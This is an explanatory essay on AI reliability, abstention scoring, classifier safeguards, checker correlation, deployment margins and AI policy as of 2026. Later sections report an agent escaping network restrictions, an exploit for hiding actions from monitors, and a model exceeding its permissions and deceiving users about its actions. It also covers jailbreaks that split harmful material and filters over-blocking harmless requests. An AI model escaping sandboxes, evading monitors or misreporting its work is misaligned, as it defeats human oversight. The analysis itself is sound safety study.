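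*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers train agents heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If reliability comes from that training, it may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

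### Measurements that would settle it

The 80% horizon can't show which of the two views is right because, like the 50% horizon, it mixes tasks that an agent always solves with tasks that it sometimes solves. METR already runs each task six times, so it could report the share of tasks at each length that an agent solves in all six runs, in some and in none. If, on the same tasks, the share with mixed results shrank from one model to the next and the share solved every time grew, greater capability would be making agents dependable on those tasks.

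Researchers should also compare models at equal accuracy. They could take a set of tasks on which an old model averages 80% and a harder set on which a new model averages 80%, then count how many tasks each model solves on every attempt. If the new model does no better, its users will find it as erratic as the old one on tasks that are equally hard for it. The comparison would also show whether larger models are less consistent or just fail less uniformly.

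High reliability takes a lot of testing to establish. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without an error, so a tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For 0.1% the number is about 3,000, and for 0.001% it is about 300,000. That much testing is practical for short tasks with automatic marking, but not for tasks that take a person a week and that another person has to mark.

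The test attempts also have to vary as they would in use. An agent can succeed three thousand times with one wording of a request and still fail when a customer phrases it differently, so the tests should include rewordings, failed tools and changed formats. Testers could record whether the agent detected each failure and whether a second attempt fixed it. An agent that fails 5% of the time but catches nearly all of its errors before acting may be safer to run unsupervised than one that fails 1% of the time and never detects its errors.

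## Margins around a deployed system and what they cost

A system that detects a likely error still needs a safer option than continuing. Developers can let it decline to answer, put filters around it, add a second system to check it, or have it ask a person. These protections are mostly outside the model, so developers can adjust them after release without the retraining that adversarial training requires. They are also margins, because on an ordinary day they mainly use computing and staff time and cause some requests to be refused.

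### Declining to answer

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces abstention, the option of giving no answer, to work by Chow in 1970 on when it is better to reject a case than to risk an error. If a wrong answer costs £100 and passing the case to staff costs £10, a system should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

In practice, the system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Suppose that out of *N* questions it gets *C* right and *E* wrong, and declines the rest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses two standard measures:

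$$\text{coverage}=\frac{C+E}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E}{C+E}.$$

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions.

A hypothetical model is given 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of getting each of the first 60 right, a 70% chance on each of the next 20 and a 30% chance on each of the last 20, and its confidence scores match these chances.

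| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77 | 23 | 23% |
| 50% | 80 | 71 | 9 | 11% |
| 90% | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5% |

A curve of error rate against coverage, plotted for every possible threshold, shows a buyer how many questions the system can answer at an acceptable error rate. Here, cutting the error rate from 23% to 5% means giving up 20 correct answers and finding someone else to handle 40 questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as choosing a threshold that keeps errors within a limit while letting the system answer as much as possible.

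The curve depends on the confidence score as well as the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B, a small language model, on a multiple-choice science test. The first was based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and the second on the same model's check of that answer. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% with the first score and 27.1% with the second. A buyer who could accept a 10% error rate could use the model on 0.9% of questions with the first score and 46.3% with the second. The improvement was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where another score based on word probabilities did better than self-checking.

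If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve is flat, and the system is as likely to withhold a right answer as a wrong one. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks showed roughly this pattern. A threshold can also stop working when conditions change, as DenseNet-121's did at Stanford.

### Why tests reward guessing

Even a model that can tell when it is unsure may have learned to guess anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. The model in the table gets 77 points by answering everything and 57 by answering only the questions it is surest about. Developers who train or choose models by this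 score will get models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

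which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2. With a 3-point penalty, the model in the table scores 8 if it answers everything, 44 if it answers 80 questions and 48 if it answers 60.

Other common measures also implicitly put a value on abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the hallucination rate (the share of questions on which the model states something false) counts it as a success. A model that never answers therefore has a hallucination rate of zero. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy scores an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a false one, which amounts to choosing a target of 50%.

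Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, and that the designers of a public test can't know this harm, so they propose an openly stated target as a compromise. Their case rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks, so we don't yet know how much a change in scoring would reduce false answers. Such a change can't help much when a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

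### Filters on requests and answers

Abstention is meant to prevent mistakes, but it doesn't stop a model from helping someone make a chemical weapon, because the model may be confident and correct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore uses separate AI systems to screen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these systems.

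1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. It might allow school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals.
2. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the developers vary them by paraphrasing, translation and other changes.
3. Two filters learn from the examples. One screens each request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, and stops the answer partway if the score gets too high.

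The developers first built a prototype for maximum robustness. Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions, and didn't find one. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make the product useless to most customers. An improved method reduced refusals to about 1.74% while covering the same range of weapons.

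A version that covered only chemical weapons cut the success rate of attacks in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

Attackers later found that they could split up or disguise harmful material so that neither filter recognised it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they first checked every conversation with a filter that cost about a third as much, and sent only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the expensive filter. Running both therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as using the expensive filter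 on everything.

The final version replaces the lightweight filter with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and forwards 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

| System | Added computation (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
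|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final system as adding about 1% to computing costs and cutting refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 87% figure overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older system refused 0.073% of traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third.

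The improvement in robustness is also uncertain, because testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system were only as robust as the version with the lightweight filter in front, the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%, assuming attempts are independent. If it were only as robust as the older system, the chance would be about 12%. The reduction in computation is much clearer, and nothing in the tests suggests that it reduced robustness.

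### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters deliberately set to block many requests that the company considered probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". With this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filters will usually reach only harmless material. Average refusal rates are a poor measure of how the filters affect people whose work is close to a forbidden topic.

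Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries at first. Blocked requests went to a less capable model. This is usually better for the user than a refusal, but someone asking about their own test results still got a weaker answer. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as saying the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

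According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the model for everone by weeks or months. In August, more precise filters sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still went there. Much of the over-refusal was therefore a temporary consequence of releasing the model earlier.

The margin can also grow after release. Amazon researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says the technique had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, so programmers were putting up with more false alarms to guard against a fairly minor weakness.

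### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. The chance that both miss one is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses}).$$

If two filters each miss 5% of what they should catch and their errors are independent, together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss 2.5%, ten times as much. Testing each filter on its own would give the same results in both cases.

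The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the filters. Suppose each one also flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the other.

| Rule | Harmful missed, independent errors | Harmful missed, shared errors | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter objects | 0.25% | 2.5% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both object | 9.75% | 7.5% | 0.01% |

Adding a checker therefore doesn't automatically make a system safer. A second filter that can overrule the first will reduce refusals and let more harmful requests through. Running a filter that uses less compute first has the same weakness, since the second filter never sees what the first one misses. That is why Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to send the second far more requests than it would be acceptable to refuse.

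*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

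These percentages can't be used directly in the formula above, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula uses how often the second model fails when the first does. The percentages matter most when one model marks another's work, because the marker will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

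Voting also works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Giving weak models the same vote as the best one may explain some of the shortfall, but a majority vote would have corrected most independent mistakes.

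A designer who wants checkers with independent errors should look for ones that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's internal numbers. They found that its errors overlapped less with those of an external filter than two external filters' errors overlapped with each other. Combining the probe with a small external filter also stopped more attacks than combining two external filters, even though the probe needed far less compute than an external filter.

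### When everyone relies on one model

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail at once. It can affect separate organisations that never chose to depend on each other. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers and random, independent rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 employers used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

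Some of the rejected applicants are unsuitable for the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would also reject many of the same people. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that shared rankings can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more employers to choose from. But an applicant whom a model misjudges is better off if the next employer uses a different method. Fifty employers who each test their own software carefully can still mistakenly reject the same applicants, because none of them tests the market as a whole.

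Access to a model is also a shared dependency. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The suspension had no technical cause. A business that ran its main system and its backup on Fable 5 would have lost both at once, however many copies it had paid for. An older model could have taken over, but only if the business had kept its software compatible with that model.

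### Cars that stopped to ask

Handing doubtful cases to a person works well as long as they arrive one at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, some in the middle of the street.

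Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation that the requests backed up. Some cars waited long enough to add to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. As the power cut went on, Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

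A backlog can build quickly. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute from cars that stop to ask for help, and normally receive two. Cars rarely wait, and four-fifths of the staff's capacity looks like waste. If a power cut raises requests to 12 a minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait six minutes. Every car is working properly, and each may be right to stop and ask. A test with a single car would not reveal the backlog, because it would show only a cautious car that gets an answer within seconds.

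Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them might mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff and software treat each car separately.

Waymo doesn't say how many cars stopped or for how long, so the disruption can't be compared with the crashes that the checks may have prevented. Waymo responded by giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That means fewer stops, but also fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. Waymo could have kept all the checks by hiring more staff, but it would have had to pay them even when there was no power cut.

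### Alarms, staged release and rollback

Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts. An alarm for data drift compares a system's recent inputs or outputs with those from a period when it worked well. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 X-rays a week and normally flags 5% of them, or about 50. Chance will rarely take the weekly number below 30 or above 70, so an alarm set at those limits would go off by mistake less than once in five years. If a new scanner cut the rate to 0.5%, the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week.

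A smaller change is much harder to notice. If the rate fell from 5% to 4%, the alarm would have only about a 4% chance of going off in any given week. Narrower limits would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who keep checking false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously. The alarm also misses changes that don't affect the total number of patients flagged, such as one more missed illness for every extra healthy patient flagged. To catch those changes, a hospital has to compare some of the system's answers with confirmed diagnoses, which takes doctors' time.

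In a staged release, developers expose a new version to a little real use before they rely on it. They may begin with a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes real traffic without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final filters for a month, and the 0.05% refusal rate comes from that trial. Next, developers might send 1% of traffic to the new version, then 10%, then all of it. If a fault harms one in 1,000 requests and the system handles a million a day, a full release harms 1,000 users on the first day, while a 1% release harms about ten. Ten cases are enough to reveal the fault if anyone can recognise it. Staging slows the release, and developers have to run two versions side by side.

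A staged release can easily miss a fault like Waymo's backlog, because the backlog comes from scale. One per cent of a fleet produces 1% of the requests, which the staff can handle. There may also be no power cut in an ordinary month. To find such faults, a developer has to create the conditions that cause them, for example by simulating thousands of requests in an hour.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. Developers have to keep the old version ready and avoid changes it can't work with, such as a new data format. Rollback is quick and doesn't depend on understanding the fault, so it is often the easiest way to recover from a bad update. It can't undo what the system has already done, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. It also doesn't help when the failure comes from a change in the system's surroundings, such as a power cut that turns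 off traffic lights, because the old version will face the same conditions.

### Safeguards that cause failures

Critics of adding more safeguards can point out that each one is another part that can fail. During the tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the software around the filters. The bug let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Waymo's confirmation checks are a more awkward case because they caused trouble while working as intended.

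Hidden safeguards can also mislead people about how a system behaves. Fable 5 initially had some safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them sooner with few false positives. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Someone who doesn't know that a filter has affected an answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task, or rely on an answer they would otherwise have checked.

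A developer's own tests can make a system look more robust than it is. No one in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak (a single method that gets nearly complete answers to all the target questions) for the version with two filters in sequence. Experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

More basically, protection encourages people to take more risk. If a filter stops 95% of attacks but leads a company to release a model to 20 times as many attackers, as many attacks will succeed as before. Anthropic says it used strong safeguards so it could release Fable 5 widely and soon. To judge their effect on safety, one should therefore compare the release with a later or more limited one, as well as with an unprotected Fable 5. The filters look less impressive in the first comparison, but it also has to count what users gained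 from having the model earlier.

These objections are a good reason to be selective about safeguards, but not to do without them. A filter that cuts successful attacks from 86% to under 5% is useful even if its software occasionally has bugs. But it is a mistake to test each protection alone and assume that the whole system will work. For a fleet of driverless cars, a proper test would include the remote staff, the phone network and hundreds of cars requesting help at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and cut the phone network at the same time, so a car that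 stops to request help might get no answer.

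## Who sets the balance between performance and robustness

When Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco blackout, they held up the people behind them, who had no say in how many remote staff the company employed. Developers usually decide how robust a system will be and pay for the protection. If other people bear some of the harm when the system fails, a developer can save money by choosing less protection than those people would want.

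### Bearing a quarter of the harm

Let *s* be a developer's yearly spending on protection, *p(s)* the chance of a serious failure that year, *H* the total harm from a failure, and *b* the share of that harm that the developer bears through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Then the two sides want different things:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{everyone together: minimise}\quad & s+p(s)\,H\\ \text{the developer: minimise}\quad & s+b\,p(s)\,H\end{aligned}$$

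Suppose a failure would do £1,000 million of harm. Without protection, it has a 10% chance of happening each year, and spending £*s* million on protection lowers that to 10% divided by (1 + *s*). The first million halves the chance, and each later million reduces it by less.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Spending it chooses | Yearly chance of failure | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
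|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £9m | 1% | £19m |
| 25% | £4m | 2% | £24m |
| 4% | £1m | 5% | £51m |

The developer that bears a quarter of the harm saves an average of £2.5 million a year by spending £4 million instead of £9 million, while everyone else's expected losses rise by £7.5 million. The developer hasn't miscalculated, and better information about the risk wouldn't change its choice.

The share *b* depends on courts, insurers, customers and the developer's size. A start-up worth £100 million can't pay for £1,000 million of damage, so it bears at most a tenth. The share can also exceed 100%. If one fatal crash led a city to ban a whole fleet of driverless cars, the operator might lose more than the crash cost, and would then have reason to be more cautious than the public needs it to be.

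### Two developers and one set of customers

Competition can lower spending further. Suppose two developers each bear a quarter of the harm from their own failures. If one spends £1 million more than the other on protection, it loses £3 million of business to its rival, because its model comes out later or refuses more requests. Each developer's average yearly cost, in millions of pounds, is as follows:

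| | Rival spends £4m | Rival spends £1.5m |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends £4m | 9 | 16.5 |
| Developer spends £1.5m | 4 | 11.5 |

Each developer is better off financially spending £1.5 million, whatever its rival does, so both do. Neither wins customers from the other, and each ends up £2.5 million a year worse off than if both had spent £4 million. The yearly chance of a failure at each company doubles from 2% to 4%.

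Customers can't easily correct this. They see benchmark scores, some of them faulty, on the day of release, while a rare failure may take years to appear. A developer with a 4% yearly chance of failure has an 82% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 90% for a developer with a 2% yearly chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the safer developer from the other.

The £3 million is invented, and in some markets the sign could be reversed, because a bank or hospital that can test a system properly may pay extra for the more robust one. Evidence from Anthropic is mixed. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, the company's prospectus of October 2026 warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also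 reward caution. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates name a practice just to fit in. Recruits can also judge such practices, whereas most customers never see them.

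### When paying beforehand is cheaper

Even a developer that bears all the harm can spend too little on robustness if it judges a system by its costs in ordinary months. Suppose two hospitals run identical booking systems, each costing £100,000 a month and handling 10,000 appointments, or £10 per appointment. One hospital then spends another £5,000 a month on backup equipment and trained staff. Its cost rises to £10.50 per appointment, but it sees no more patients.

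Suppose a cyberattack hits both hospitals. Hospital A loses half its appointments for two months and spends £150,000 on repairs. Hospital B loses a tenth of its appointments for one month and spends £20,000.

| Cost per appointment | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| A year with no attack | £10.00 | £10.50 |
| A year with one attack | £12.27 | £10.76 |
| Four years with one attack | £10.53 | £10.56 |

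The protection pays for itself if attacks come more often than about once every three years and nine months. Hospital B looks less efficient until the attack, so a manager judged on a single year without an attack has a good reason to copy hospital A.

Cost per appointment also leaves out most of the harm to patients who lose their appointments. If each lost appointment does £50 of harm, the protection is worthwhile even when attacks come only once every nine or ten years. If attacks came every six years, for example, a hospital that looked only at its own unit costs would skip protection that its patients would want.

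England's National Health Service had this problem in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware encrypted files on computers around the world. It spread to 80 of 236 hospital organisations in England and cost the health department an estimated $120 million. The danger was already known. Ransomware had hit two hospitals in the previous year, and all 88 hospitals that auditors had checked had failed their security assessment. The service's technology body had also told hospitals to install the updates that would have stopped the attack, but those updates did little for the day-to-day running of a hospital.

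Spending as much as $120 million on protection would have been justified only if everyone had known the attack was coming. If such an attack has a 10% chance of happening each year and protection would prevent all the damage, that protection is worth up to $12 million a year.

### What Article 15 requires

A law can make developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause, or it can require a minimum level of protection. The EU's AI Act sets such a minimum for high-risk systems, which include those that help decide university admissions or credit and those built into medical devices. Article 15 requires them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to attacks. Backup systems are one permitted way to do this.

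The EU AI Act never defines robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness covers accidental causes of failure, such as a change of X-ray machine, while cybersecurity covers deliberate ones. Adversarial training would therefore mostly help a developer meet the cybersecurity requirement. They also note that the Act's wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because developers have more control over accidents. Complete protection against attacks is unrealistic to require because an attacker can search for an input that breaks the system.

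It is hard to tell how much robustness the law requires, because "appropriate" suggests a balance while "as resilient as possible" suggests a maximum. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as a general principle and "as resilient as possible" as what that principle means for robustness. Taken literally, that would be absurd, because the most robust classifier gives every image the same answer. But other articles let developers take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against each other, and leave some acceptable risk. With those allowances, the strict and lenient readings are probably close in practice, though a court could still adopt either.

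Developers also choose how to measure accuracy, which affects how robust a system looks. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 looked robust when judged by its AUROC but not by its detection of oedema, and a seller free to choose would use the AUROC. Nolte and colleagues want standards to limit developers' choice of measure.

They find "consistently" and "lifecycle" just as unclear. A regulator could measure consistency by how much accuracy varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and the Act sets no limit on it. "Lifecycle" might mean the years a system is in use, or everything from design to retirement.

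Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues think developers must assess each component and then combine the results. That alone would be a weak test, because two filters that each do well separately may fail on the same inputs. An assessor has to test them together to find out.

### Standards that are late

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle many of these questions. They are technical specifications that the European Commission approves, and developers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to finish them by 30 April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline, and the lack of standards became one of the main arguments for postponing the duties. In 2026 the EU moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit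 decisions, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay is defensible because, without standards, developers have to guess what "appropriate" means and may spend money on the wrong tests. But until the duties apply, developers in areas without their own safety laws keep most of the freedom described in the cost-sharing model.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines robustness in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Its definition, taken from an international standard, is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A system that is always 20% accurate would meet this definition. NIST also asks that a robust system limit harm to people in unexpected settings. A driverless taxi that pulls over safely in a blackout may meet this further requirement,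 even though it doesn't meet the definition because it has stopped performing as a taxi.

### A model that did more and asked less

The companies themselves made the main decisions of 2026 about the most advanced general-purpose models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it did so because the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks it had permission to do and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done.

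The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user, or turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, and that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles.

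Suppose an agent that never stops to ask completes eight more tasks in every hundred than one that does, but exceeds its authority in two. It is better overall only if exceeding its authority does less harm, on average, than leaving four tasks unfinished. The user benefits from the finished tasks, while the owner of an outside service may suffer the harm, so the user and the public could disagree about which agent is better. Staying within its authority also depends partly on the agent's aims, so making its abilities more robust wouldn't fix the problem.

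Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two previous models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. So the decision reflects the limit OpenAI set at the time, and another company might have set a different one.

By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, thezvi found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using a model from Anthropic. This is one user's opinion, and it doesn't show that safety work made the model less useful. But if many customers feel the same way, OpenAI has the kind of disadvantage described in the two-developer model.

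### Eleven days without training

OpenAI also paused training because of a different model. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

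OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

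This is fairly good evidence that a short pause can be worthwhile when a company has something specific to repair. It is weaker evidence about whether the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't checked whether it had.

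### Slowing the whole industry

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. In November he announced that his own company, Anthropic, would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, until January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

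The delay is only partial because smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. This is a serious problem for any voluntary pause, because even a sincere developer can't reassure a rival that has no way to check its claims.

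Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls on Congress to apply similar limits to everyone and proposes principles for the law. It would require testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and regulators could block the training or release of models too capable for their safeguards. In the two-developer example, such a law would move both companies to £4 million at once, so both would save money without losing customers.

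Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results gives this view some support, because no law forced it to. Companies with different models and safeguards may also need different amounts of time, and a common delay would hold up even careful companies. But a company's restraint protects the public only from its own models, and the public may end up no safer if the company's customers move to a less cautious rival.

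China creates the same difficulty between countries. It has called the campaign for a slower pace a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, and a US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this matters less than people often assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If US companies kept finished models private for six more months, Chinese developers would have six fewer months of new models to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same. Limiting US developers' computing power would shrink their lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. By that reasoning, the US should lose less of its lead by withholding a finished model than by delaying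 the training of a new one.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's proposals are far too weak. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than any American lead, so he wants an immediate pause and a deal with China. Six weeks at one company can't settle this disagreement, which is mostly about how long the safety work will take.

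### What waiting costs

Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He accepts that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits, and he rejects a complete pause. Developers receive only part of the value of a cure and bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so a company that considers only its own profits could be too slow as well as too careless.

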